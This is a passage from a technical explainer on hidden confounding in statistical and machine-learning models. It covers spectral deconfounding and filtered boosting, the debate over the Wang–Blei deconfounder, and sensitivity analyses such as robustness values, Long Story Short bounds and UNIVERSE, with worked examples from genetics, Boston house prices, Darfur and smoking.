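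The researchers also used 491 samples of human muscle, with activity levels for 14,713 genes and 65 variables that serve as proxies for hidden confounders. For each of 500 randomly chosen outcome genes, they used each method to select up to 20 other genes as predictors, before and after removing the influence of some or all of the 65 variables. Across the 500 outcomes, the selections changed less with Trim and LAVA than with the lasso. The two methods were therefore more stable, but they could have selected the same wrong genes both times.

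Geneticists often make much the same correction without choosing a number of components. They treat the dense coefficients as random draws, called random effects, with variance σ_r². If the remaining noise has variance σ_e², the unexplained part of Y has variance σ_r²d² + σ_e² along a direction with singular value d. Weighted least squares gives less weight to directions with more unexplained variance. Nava and colleagues show that the resulting weights are the same as LAVA's when nλ₂ = σ_e²/σ_r².

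### Boosting on filtered residuals

These methods began with linear models. *Spectral Deconfounding for High-Dimensional Sparse Additive Models* (2023) extends them to additive models, whose shape functions can bend. In *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting*, Nava and colleagues extend them to boosted trees. Their method trains a model as follows:

1. Subtract the current predictions from the outcomes to get the residuals.
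2. Split the residuals along the directions of the input table and multiply each part by its weight w. Leave unchanged anything that lies outside those directions.
3. Fit a small tree to the filtered residuals and add a fraction of it, called the learning rate, to the model.
4. Re-estimate σ_r² and σ_e² from what the model has not yet explained, and update the weights.
5. Repeat these steps, but stop before the model has learned the confounding.

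The last step is essential because the filter only slows down learning along the leading directions. Nava and colleagues prove this for a simpler version that uses linear regressions instead of trees and keeps the weights fixed. After m rounds with learning rate ν, that version has learned a share of 1 − (1 − νw)ᵐ of the pattern along each direction. In the small example, LAVA's weight is about 0.009 for the leading direction and 0.5 for a typical one. With a learning rate of 0.05, the shares are as follows:

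| Rounds | Ordinary boosting, every direction | Filtered boosting, typical direction | Filtered boosting, leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 5% |
| 200 | 100% | 99% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Ordinary boosting learns the confounding as fast as everything else. After 200 rounds, filtered boosting has learned almost everything except the leading direction, but after 10,000 rounds it has learned the confounding too.

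The theorem assumes that the causal signal hardly varies along the leading directions. The small example violates this assumption because U also affects X₁. Along the leading direction, Y rises by about 3 units for each unit of U, and X₁'s real effect accounts for 1 of those units. The linear version should therefore stop after roughly 870 rounds, when it has learned about a third of the pattern along that direction, but nothing in the data shows when it has reached that point.

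Trees can partly avoid this problem. A tree that splits only on X₁ changes the predictions along every direction, so the directions without confounding largely determine what it learns, as in the one-input regression above. But Nava and colleagues use the theorem only as a guide for trees, which it doesn't cover.

### How the tuning works

The analyst has to decide how strongly to shrink the leading directions and when to stop. Nava and colleagues set the shrinkage with empirical Bayes, choosing the values of σ_r² and σ_e² that make the observed outcomes most likely given the current model. If the model's residuals still have a strong pattern along the leading directions, the estimate of σ_r² rises and the filter becomes stronger. The fixed rule from Ćevid and colleagues uses only the inputs, so it applies the same filter whether or not the confounders affect the outcome.

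Cross-validation chooses when to stop by scoring the model on held-out cases. These cases come from the same population as the training data, so a model that has learned the confounding normally scores better. Ćevid and colleagues had the same problem with the lasso, where cross-validation chose a penalty that was too small.

Nava and colleagues therefore add the estimated random effect to the model's predictions when they score the held-out cases. The random effect already predicts the pattern along the leading directions, so the score improves little if the trees learn it too. In their regression simulations, this stopping rule ended training at nearly the same point as one that used the true causal function, while ordinary boosting ran for too many rounds.

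### Results in simulations

The main simulations had 1,000 cases, 250 inputs and 20 hidden confounders. Only four inputs affected the outcome, each through a randomly drawn wavy curve. The researchers repeated each setting 50 times and measured the distance between the learned function and the true causal function. Filtered boosting was consistently closer to the causal function than ordinary boosting, and its advantage grew with the number of inputs. In separate simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, it also did better in most settings, but by a smaller margin.

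These conditions suit the method well. Each confounder affects every input, and together the confounders account for about 95% of a typical input's variance. The researchers also tested less favourable conditions:

- **No confounding.** Ordinary boosting was more accurate, but the difference was small compared with what filtering gained when confounders were present.
- **Sparse confounding.** The confounders affected between 4 and all 250 of the inputs. The advantage over ordinary boosting shrank as they affected fewer inputs, but filtered boosting remained competitive even with 4.
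- **Unrelated variation.** The inputs varied strongly for reasons that had nothing to do with the confounders. Empirical Bayes did better than the fixed rule, which assumes that the largest singular values reflect confounding.
- **Curved confounding.** The hidden variable affected the outcome through its square, in a way that was uncorrelated with every input. The linear filter then did little better than ordinary boosting. A version that filters curved patterns did better.

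The result for sparse confounding offers limited reassurance because four inputs carry little information about 20 confounders, which limits how much of the confounding a model can learn. The test also provides little evidence about a single strong confounder that affects only an input of interest, as in the original small example.

*Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* (Ulmer, Scheidegger and Bühlmann, 2025) had earlier applied the Trim transform to random forests. An ordinary regression tree predicts the average outcome in each of its final groups. After the transformation, each case's value depends on all the others, so the method has to estimate the values for all the groups together. This makes it slow, and Nava and colleagues report that their boosting method was several orders of magnitude faster.

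In one simulation with 1,000 cases, 500 inputs and 20 confounders, the transformed forest ranked the four causal inputs as the four most important, but it learned an almost flat curve for one of them. In an ordinary forest, the highest-ranked causal input came 134th. In other simulations, the transformed forest did clearly better than the ordinary one once there were more than about 20 inputs, and adding inputs beyond 50 brought no further improvement.

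The forest method fixes its filter in advance, while the boosting method adjusts it to the outcome. That may explain why boosting did better in Nava and colleagues' hardest tests of sparse confounding. The forest was also less effective when there were fewer inputs than confounders.

Ulmer and colleagues also tested their forest on gene activity in 11,485 cells, using 382 genes to predict the activity of another. As they added stronger artificial confounding, the ordinary forest's predictions changed much more than the transformed forest's. Without added confounding, the two forests made nearly the same predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the transformation corrects any confounding already in the data.

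### House prices with the location hidden

Nava and colleagues' real-data study uses house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston. Location affects prices and is related to many neighbourhood characteristics, such as pollution and crime. The researchers trained a reference model that included each tract's coordinates, then trained ordinary and filtered boosting without the coordinates. The leading principal component of the remaining inputs followed a clear geographical pattern, as would be expected if location were a dense confounder.

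The mean squared difference from the reference model's predictions was 5.26 for filtered boosting and 45.40 for ordinary boosting. The estimated random effect, which should capture the influence of location, had a correlation of about 0.83 with the reference model's. As air pollution from nitrogen oxides increased, the prices predicted by ordinary boosting first rose and then dropped sharply, while those predicted by filtered boosting fell steadily, as in the reference model.

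This is good evidence that the filter can stand in for a missing variable that affects many inputs. It is weaker evidence about causal effects, because the reference model is only an estimate. The reference model adjusts for location, but other hidden differences between neighbourhoods could bias both models in the same way.

### Can an analyst reconstruct the hidden cause?

Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, proposed a more ambitious method, which they call the deconfounder. It estimates the hidden confounder from the inputs and then controls for the estimate:

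1. Fit a factor model, in which a few hidden variables explain why the inputs are related.
2. Hide some of the input values and check that the model predicts them well.
3. Use the model to estimate each case's hidden variables.
4. Include these estimates as controls in a model of the outcome.

One of their examples estimates how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre affects both the cast and the revenue, and it makes certain actors appear together. A factor model of the casts might therefore capture genre even if nobody recorded it.

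They argue that if the inputs are unrelated to one another among cases with the same estimated hidden variables, no confounder that affects several inputs can remain, because it would keep those inputs related. A hidden confounder that affects only one input could still remain, so they assume that none exists. They argue that this assumption is weaker than assuming that every confounder has been measured, especially when there are many inputs.

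Critics showed that these assumptions are not enough. D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, constructed linear models that have different causal effects but produce identical data. In the 100-input example, the same data could come from effects of 1 and 0 with confounding, or 1.02 and 0.02 without it. In D'Amour's own example, the effects that fit the data equally well ranged from having the wrong sign to being almost twice as large as the truth.

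Adding inputs does not always narrow that range. D'Amour describes a case in which the confounder's influence on each input weakens as the number of inputs grows, so the confounder can never be fully inferred from all of them together. Each input's effect also shrinks, and the possible error stays just as large relative to that effect.

D'Amour also proved that if there is any confounding, an analyst with a uniquely determined factor model still needs assumptions about the form of the relationship between the outcome, the inputs and the confounder. Even if the inputs reveal the confounder exactly, all cases with the same inputs have the same value of the confounder, so there are no data on what those inputs would do at a different value.

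Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen gave a simpler kind of counterexample in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). Two inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. A hidden variable W is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Because the inputs are independent, there is no correlation between them for a factor model to explain. Neither input alone is related to W, but together they determine it. If W affects the outcome, it distorts comparisons between combinations of the inputs.

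Wang and Blei replied in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) that this example breaks their assumption that the inputs "pinpoint" the substitute confounder, meaning that the inputs' values determine it exactly. They are right, but this assumption makes the method much harder to justify, because a finite number of noisy inputs usually cannot determine a hidden variable exactly. In the 100-input example, even the best estimate of U has an error variance of about 0.01.

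In an earlier reply, also called *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), Wang and Blei acknowledged that the method reduces some bias but increases variance. They don't recommend it when the inputs affect one another, as they do in a time series.

### Does the deconfounder improve on plain regression?

Grimmer, Knox and Stewart, in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2020, final version 2023), asked what the deconfounder adds if its assumptions hold. They showed that pinpointing the confounders requires each one to affect an unlimited number of inputs, and its total influence to keep growing as inputs are added. Under those conditions, a plain regression of the outcome on all the inputs also becomes unbiased. In the small example with p inputs, the bias in each coefficient is 2/(p + 1), which is 1 with one input, 0.02 with 100 and 0.002 with 1,000.

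The reason is that the deconfounder calculates its substitute from the inputs, so the substitute contains no information that the inputs lack. One version of the method controls for the substitute but includes only some of the inputs, and it needs further assumptions about the effects of the inputs it leaves out. The adjustment for the average earlier in this section likewise worked because the other 99 effects were zero.

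Grimmer and colleagues reran all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers. Neither the deconfounder nor plain regression was reliably better than the other.

The spectral methods are still useful despite this criticism. Nava and colleagues accept that the bias in each coefficient can vanish, but point out that many tiny errors can add up to a large error in the predictions. In the 100-input example, the false coefficients are 0.02 each, but together they produce a pattern with a variance of about 4, twice that of X₁'s real contribution. A lasso or a boosted model that favours simple fits can still learn this pattern and attribute it to a few inputs. Plain regression also has no unique solution when there are more inputs than cases, which is common in genetics.

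The small errors also matter when someone changes many inputs together. Raising all 100 inputs by one unit would raise Y by 1, but the plain regression predicts a rise of 2.98. Adding more inputs makes each coefficient more accurate but brings this prediction closer to 3.

The deconfounder did badly on the film data. Stan Lee, the comic-book writer, appears for a total of about 200 seconds in Marvel's superhero films. According to Grimmer and colleagues, both the deconfounder and plain regression estimated that these cameos multiplied a film's revenue more than eightfold, a larger effect than for any of the 900 other actors. Lee's estimated total contribution was $15.5 billion. Adjusting for each film's budget gave far more reasonable results. A film's budget affects the casting of many actors, so it is the kind of confounder that the factor model should have found.

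In *Comment* (2019), D'Amour doubted that the deconfounder could give a single reliable estimate, but still considered Wang and Blei's work important. D'Amour thought the deconfounder's description of shared confounding could help analysts work out how sensitive an estimate is to hidden confounders.

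## How strong would a hidden confounder have to be to overturn a finding?

An analyst who cannot remove the bias from a hidden confounder can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong the confounder would have to be to explain a finding away. The analysis cannot show whether such a confounder exists, but it sets a minimum strength that any proposed confounder has to meet.

### Smoking and lung cancer

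In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) recounts that Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in 1959 that the gene could account for this only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which they considered implausible.

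The proof is short. Suppose smoking has no effect and the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, the ratio of their risks is

(1 + (r − 1)p₁) / (1 + (r − 1)p₀)

This ratio is at most p₁/p₀, however dangerous the gene is, and at most r, however unevenly the gene is spread. The gene would therefore also have to raise the risk at least ninefold. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes Cornfield and colleagues as writing that "no such agent has been found or suggested."

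Geneticists later found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher was right that such genes exist. But among people who smoke the same amount, those with two copies of such a variant have only about 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer as those with none. Even if every smoker had two copies and every non-smoker had none, the variant alone would produce a ratio of about 1.7, not 9.

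### A bias formula with two unknowns

Cornfield's argument works for ratios of risks. For regression coefficients, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrote the omitted variable bias formula in terms of two shares, which statisticians call partial R² values:

- R²_X is the share of the variation in X that the hidden confounder explains, after the other inputs have explained what they can.
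- R²_Y is the share of the variation in Y that the hidden confounder explains, after X and the other inputs have explained what they can.

The size of the bias is

√(R²_Y · R²_X / (1 − R²_X)) × SD(Y left over) / SD(X left over)

SD is the standard deviation. The analyst can calculate the last fraction from the data, so only the two shares are unknown. Unlike the original formula, this one does not depend on the confounder's units. It also gives an upper limit on the bias from several confounders acting together, even when their effects are nonlinear or interact.

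In the small example, U explains half the variance of X. It also explains two-thirds of the variance that X leaves in Y, because adding U reduces the mean squared error from 3 to 1. The bias is therefore √(2/3 × 1) × √(3/2) = 1, as before.

The robustness value summarises the formula in one number. It is the share R that a confounder would have to explain of both X and Y to reduce the estimate to zero. To calculate it, the analyst divides the estimate by its standard error, squares the result and divides by the degrees of freedom (the number of cases minus the number of fitted coefficients). If the answer is f², then

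R = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

A confounder that explains less than a share R of the residual variance in both the treatment and the outcome cannot reduce the estimate to zero. A confounder that explains more than R of one and less than R of the other might, so the analyst has to put both shares into the full formula.

In the small example, f² is 8/3 and the robustness value is about 77%. U explains less than that share of the residual variance in X and in Y, and it doesn't account for the whole slope, since X does affect Y. But the learned slope is still twice the causal effect. A high robustness value supports the claim that there is some effect, but it doesn't mean the estimated size is accurate. A confounder would need to explain only 55% of each residual variance to halve the slope.

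### Violence and attitudes to peace in Darfur

Cinelli and Hazlett's main example comes from a survey of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan. They use data on 1,276 people who were in their villages during attacks in 2003 and 2004 to study whether those who were injured became more or less willing to make peace. After adjustment for village, gender and other characteristics, injured people scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace.

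A defender of this result can argue that the attackers had little ability to choose their victims within a village. Aircraft dropped crude bombs, and the militia knew almost nothing about the people it attacked, although it did target women for sexual violence. A critic can reply that bombs may have hit village centres more often, and that people living there may have had different attitudes.

The estimate is 4.18 times its standard error, and the regression has 783 degrees of freedom. So f² is 4.18²/783, or about 0.022, and the robustness value is 13.9%. A confounder would have to explain 13.9% of the remaining variation in both injuries and attitudes to eliminate the estimate. Explaining 7.6% of both would be enough to make it statistically insignificant. In the extreme case where the confounder explains all the remaining variation in attitudes, it would need to explain only 2.2% of the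 remaining variation in injuries to eliminate the estimate.

The same test applies to the critic's theory. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the index by about 0.4 to account for the result, which is a very large difference between neighbours in a small village.

The study of right heart catheterisation from the section on second proxies is more fragile. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) uses an ordinary regression to estimate that the procedure lowers the chance of surviving 30 days by 4.2 percentage points. The robustness value is coincidentally also 4.2%, and 1.7% is enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

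### Comparing the confounder with a measured variable

Few people can tell whether 13.9% is a lot, so many analysts use a benchmark. They ask what would happen if the hidden confounder were as strong as some variable they did measure. The table uses results from *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett's guide to software for these calculations.

| Assumed strength of the hidden confounder | Estimated effect of injury on support for peace |
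|---|---|
| No hidden confounder | 0.097 |
| As strong as gender | 0.075 |
| Twice as strong as gender | 0.053 |
| Three times as strong as gender | 0.030 |
| 10% as strong as village | 0.02 |
| 20% as strong as village | −0.068 |

The conclusion depends heavily on the benchmark. Gender is a reasonable choice here because it was the main thing attackers could see and act on within a village. Village explains far more of both injuries and attitudes, but the regression already compares people from the same village. It is hard to think of a hidden difference between neighbours that would matter even a tenth as much as village does. An analyst can also get a reassuring answer by picking a weak benchmark, which Cinelli and Hazlett warn against.

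A subtler problem is that the missing confounder also distorts the benchmark. Suppose X and Y each equal A + U plus an independent error, where A is recorded, U is hidden, and A, U and the errors are independent with variance 1. X has no effect on Y, but a regression of Y on X and A gives X a coefficient of 0.5. The analyst correctly believes that U is as strong as A, and so uses A's explanatory power in the fitted regressions as the benchmark for U. A explains 33% of the variance in X and 10% of the variance in Y that X leaves unexplained. Putting these figures into the formula reduces the coefficient only to 0.31, so X still seems to affect Y.

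In fact, U explains 50% and 33%, and including it reduces the coefficient to zero. The first share was too low because A's share of the variation in X was measured with U's contribution still present, while U's would be measured after accounting for A. The second was too low because X is a collider. Among cases with the same X, a higher A goes with a lower U, which hides part of A's effect on Y. Cinelli and Hazlett's formulas correct for both problems and give the right answer in this example.

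Analysts also have to decide what "as strong as" means. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that there are many ways to define the relative importance of recorded and hidden variables, and each leads to a different check. Economists often report a measure called Oster's delta, where a large value suggests that hidden variables would have to be very important to reduce an effect to zero. But Masten and Poirier (2022) showed that a much smaller value can be enough to reverse the effect's sign.

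### Bounds for effects learned by flexible models

The formula so far assumes a linear regression. In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli, Newey, Sharma and Syrgkanis extend it to average effects estimated with any machine-learning model. The bias becomes a product of four terms:

ρ × C_Y × C_X × S

- **S** is a scale that the analyst estimates from the data with double machine learning. It is smaller if the recorded inputs explain more of the outcome, and larger if they explain more of the treatment, because less independent variation in the treatment is then left to learn from.
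- **C_Y** is the square root of the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the confounder explains.
- **C_X** measures how much the confounder improves predictions of the treatment. For a yes-or-no treatment in a fully flexible model, C_X² is the proportional increase in average precision, where precision is 1/(p(1 − p)) and p is a person's predicted chance of treatment.
- **ρ** is the correlation between the errors that leaving out the confounder causes in the two models. It lies between −1 and 1, and the cautious choice is to assume the worst case.

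A confounder can have large values of C_Y and C_X and still cause no bias if ρ is zero. For example, if X = U² and Y is a linear function of X and U, then U determines X completely, but the coefficient on X is still correct as long as U is normally distributed around zero.

The researchers apply the formula to 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that American employers offer. In 1991 survey data, people whose employers offered a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than people whose employers did not. Adjusting for income, age, education and other characteristics with random forests reduced the difference to about $9,000 in a model that assumed the same effect for everyone, and to about $8,000 in a fully flexible model. The robustness values, which here allow for sampling error, were 5.4% for the first model and 4.5% for the second.

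The researchers then considered the possibility that firms that add money to their employees' accounts may differ from other firms in hidden ways. Using the largest typical contribution, 5% of salary over three years, they assumed that these differences explained about 4% of the remaining variation in assets and about 3% of the remaining variation in who had access to a plan. In the fully flexible model, the bias could then be as large as $4,516, which leaves an effect between $3,452 and $12,460. After accounting for sampling error, the lower limit falls to $1,383.

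A hidden variable as strong as income could overturn the finding, but one a quarter as strong could not. The researchers think a variable as strong as income is unlikely because salary matters so much when people choose a job. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how people choose jobs that no model fitted to these data can confirm.

Many older methods limit how much the confounder can change any individual's odds of treatment. *Long Story Short* proves that limiting an average is enough. This assumption is easier to defend because a confounder that matters little overall may still matter greatly for a few people. The older methods can also be too pessimistic about how closely the confounder is related to the outcome. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) notes that the conventional calculation for smoking assumes a hidden gene is perfectly correlated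 with deaths from lung cancer, although carriers are only somewhat more likely to die of it.

### Bounding the importance of an input

These bounds work for quantities that depend linearly on a model's predictions, such as an average effect. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) write in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* that importance scores such as SHAP are not linear in this way. Their method, UNIVERSE, bounds how important an input would be in an ideal model that used both the missing and the recorded variables.

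It relies on the Rashomon set, which is the collection of all models of a given type whose average error is no higher than a chosen threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold just above the error of the best model, to see whether equally good models agree about which inputs matter. UNIVERSE raises it further to allow for missing variables:

1. Imagine the ideal model, and fix the hidden variable at one value. What remains is a sub-model that uses only the recorded inputs.
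2. Each sub-model is right for cases with its own value of the hidden variable but may be wrong for the others, so it can have a higher overall error than the best ordinary model.
3. If the threshold is at least as high as the error of the worst sub-model, the Rashomon set contains every sub-model.
4. The lowest and highest importance of an input within the set therefore bound its importance in every sub-model.

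The small example shows the effect of raising the threshold, with the slope on X in place of an importance score. The best straight line has a mean squared error of 3. The sub-model for U = 0 predicts that Y equals X, and its error over all cases is 5. Lines with an error of 5 or less have slopes between 1 and 3, which just includes the causal effect of 1. The threshold must also cover the other values of U. For U = 1, the sub-model predicts X + 2 and has an error of 9, which widens the range to between 0.27 and 3.73. For U = 2, the error is 21 and the range is −1 to 5, so the analyst can no longer tell whether X raises or lowers Y.

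The first quantity the analyst must supply is the highest error of any sub-model. The second, which Donnelly and colleagues call drift, is the largest difference between an input's importance among the cases a sub-model is right for and its importance among all the others. Analysts need it because an importance score also depends on the cases used to calculate it, and nobody knows which cases belong to which sub-model.

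One of their examples shows why drift matters. X₁, X₂ and U are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If U is 0, Y equals X₁. If U is 1, Y is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 when they match. The importance of X₁ is how much a model's error rate rises when X₁ is scrambled, meaning that each case receives the X₁ of a randomly chosen case. The ideal model, which uses U, makes no errors, and scrambling X₁ raises its error rate to 50%, so the importance is 0.5. Without U, the best models are wrong 25% of the time, and scrambling X₁ raises this to 50%, so the importance is 0.25 in all of them. It is also 0.25 in both sub-models when calculated over all cases.

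The sub-model for U = 0 has an importance of 0.5 among its own cases and 0 among the others, so the drift is 0.5. Extending the estimate of 0.25 by 0.5 in each direction gives a range from −0.25 to 0.75. This range contains the right answer, but it also contains zero, even though X₁ is essential to predicting Y.

### How well does UNIVERSE work?

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on partly artificial data, since nobody knows the true importance of an input in real data with missing variables. They started with four real datasets, on criminal reoffending, college dropout, loan repayment and wine quality. They split each dataset in half and fitted a small decision tree to each half, making sure that the two trees used different inputs. They then replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions and hid which half each case came from, so the hidden variable was which tree had produced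 the outcome.

They drew samples of 100 to 500,000 cases from each dataset, 100 times for each sample size. The ranges were meant to contain the true importance at least 80% of the time, and they did on all four datasets. To achieve this, the ranges had to allow for sampling error in the set of models, sampling error in the importance scores, and drift. Without all three allowances, they could miss the true importance far too often, most clearly in the reoffending data.

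However, the researchers supplied the true values of the worst sub-model's error and the drift, which an analyst with real data would not know. The true rules were also trees of the same small size as the models in the Rashomon set. The tests therefore confirm that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show that an analyst can choose the two quantities well. The researchers also do not describe any link between a case's half and its inputs, so the hidden variable seems to have changed how the inputs affected the outcome without affecting the inputs themselves. That makes it an important missing variable, but not a confounder in the sense used here.

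The researchers also applied UNIVERSE to the original loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. The most powerful input is the external risk estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. It is important in every near-optimal model that uses the recorded inputs, but the data omit income and other facts that probably help predict repayment.

The best tree has an error rate of 0.29. If the analyst assumes no drift and raises the threshold to 0.32, the Rashomon set contains a model that ignores the risk score. The score's importance could then be zero, and allowing for drift makes this possible at a lower threshold. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features could easily replace the risk score, which would let banks give applicants more useful explanations.

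The result shows that the evidence for the score's importance is fragile, but the score may still be important. The range includes larger values as well as zero, and nobody has identified the missing feature that would take the score's place. The model that ignores the score uses only inputs the bank already has, so the bank could stop using the score today if it accepted about three more errors per hundred applicants.

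### Can anyone judge a strength that nobody can observe?

A sceptic may object that sensitivity analysis only replaces one unknown with another. Someone who does not know whether a hidden confounder exists can hardly know that it explains less than 13.9% of the variation, or that no sub-model has an error above 0.32. The data cannot settle this, because they are always compatible with zero omitted variable bias.

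Cinelli and Hazlett agree that the calculation can't settle whether a finding is sound, and they refuse to name a robustness value that would count as safe. A value of 15% might be reassuring if the researchers know how people came to receive the treatment, but it might not be in a poorly controlled study. They argue that the calculation still improves the debate. A critic of the Darfur result can't simply say that some confounder might exist. To overturn the result, even a confounder that explained all the remaining variation in attitudes would have to be more than twice as strongly related to injuries as gender was. The critic has to suggest what that confounder might be, and a defender has to explain why no such confounder exists.

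This reply is convincing for smoking, where the effect was huge and Cornfield and colleagues had also considered age, sex, marital status, city life and differences in diagnosis. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) credits their success partly to that work and says that sensitivity analysis cannot replace a careful choice of what to measure. The reply is less convincing for a typical predictive model. Analysts looking at fifty learned curves seldom know why each input has the values it does, so they have little basis for putting a limit on how strongly any curve could be confounded. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists how to use expert knowledge well in sensitivity analysis among the field's open problems.

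### Measuring hidden confounding with a trial

A randomised trial can replace some of this guesswork. If the trial and the observational data cover the same kind of people, treatment and outcome, any difference between the two estimates beyond sampling error is a sign of bias. Microsoft's data on a Windows feature, described earlier, showed such a gap. An analyst can use the size of the gap to calculate the minimum hidden confounding that could have produced it.

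In the small example, a trial would find an effect of 1, while the learned effect is 2. According to the bias formula, a confounder that causes this bias of 1 must explain at least 40% of the variation in X, even if it explains all the remaining variation in Y. U explains 50% of the variation in X. If the trial were small and its confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 1.4, the bias would be at least 0.6, and the minimum share of X's variation that the confounder must explain would fall to about 19%. An analyst who had planned to assume that hidden confounders explain at most 10% of the variation in X would know that this was too optimistic.

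An observational estimate can agree with a trial even when there are hidden confounders, because the biases from several of them may cancel out. They may also cancel out on average but not within particular groups. Many trials recruit unusual people or last only a short time, so a gap between the trial and the observational estimate can reflect a real difference in effects.

### Comparing several environments

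Without a trial, an analyst may be able to compare hospitals, regions or years. Suppose the small example describes one hospital, and a second hospital differs only in that the part of X unrelated to U has a variance of 9 instead of 1. The causal effect is 1 in both, but the learned slope is 2 in the first and 1.2 in the second. If the analyst assumes that the causal effect is the same everywhere, the difference of 0.8 means that at least one slope is wrong by 0.4 or more. The actual errors are 1 and 0.2. The comparison gives a minimum for the larger error but does not show which hospital's estimate is better.

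The slopes can also agree when both are wrong. If the hospitals differ only in the average level of U, the slope is 2 in each. However, the fitted line and the average of X are both higher where U is higher, so across many hospitals they would rise and fall together. A hidden variable that affected only Y would also move the line, but we would not expect the average of X to change with it.

This pattern suggests confounding but does not prove it. Richer regions might have higher values of X and better outcomes for unrelated reasons, and with only a few environments the two could move together by chance. If the environments are all alike, the comparison cannot detect confounding, however strong it is.
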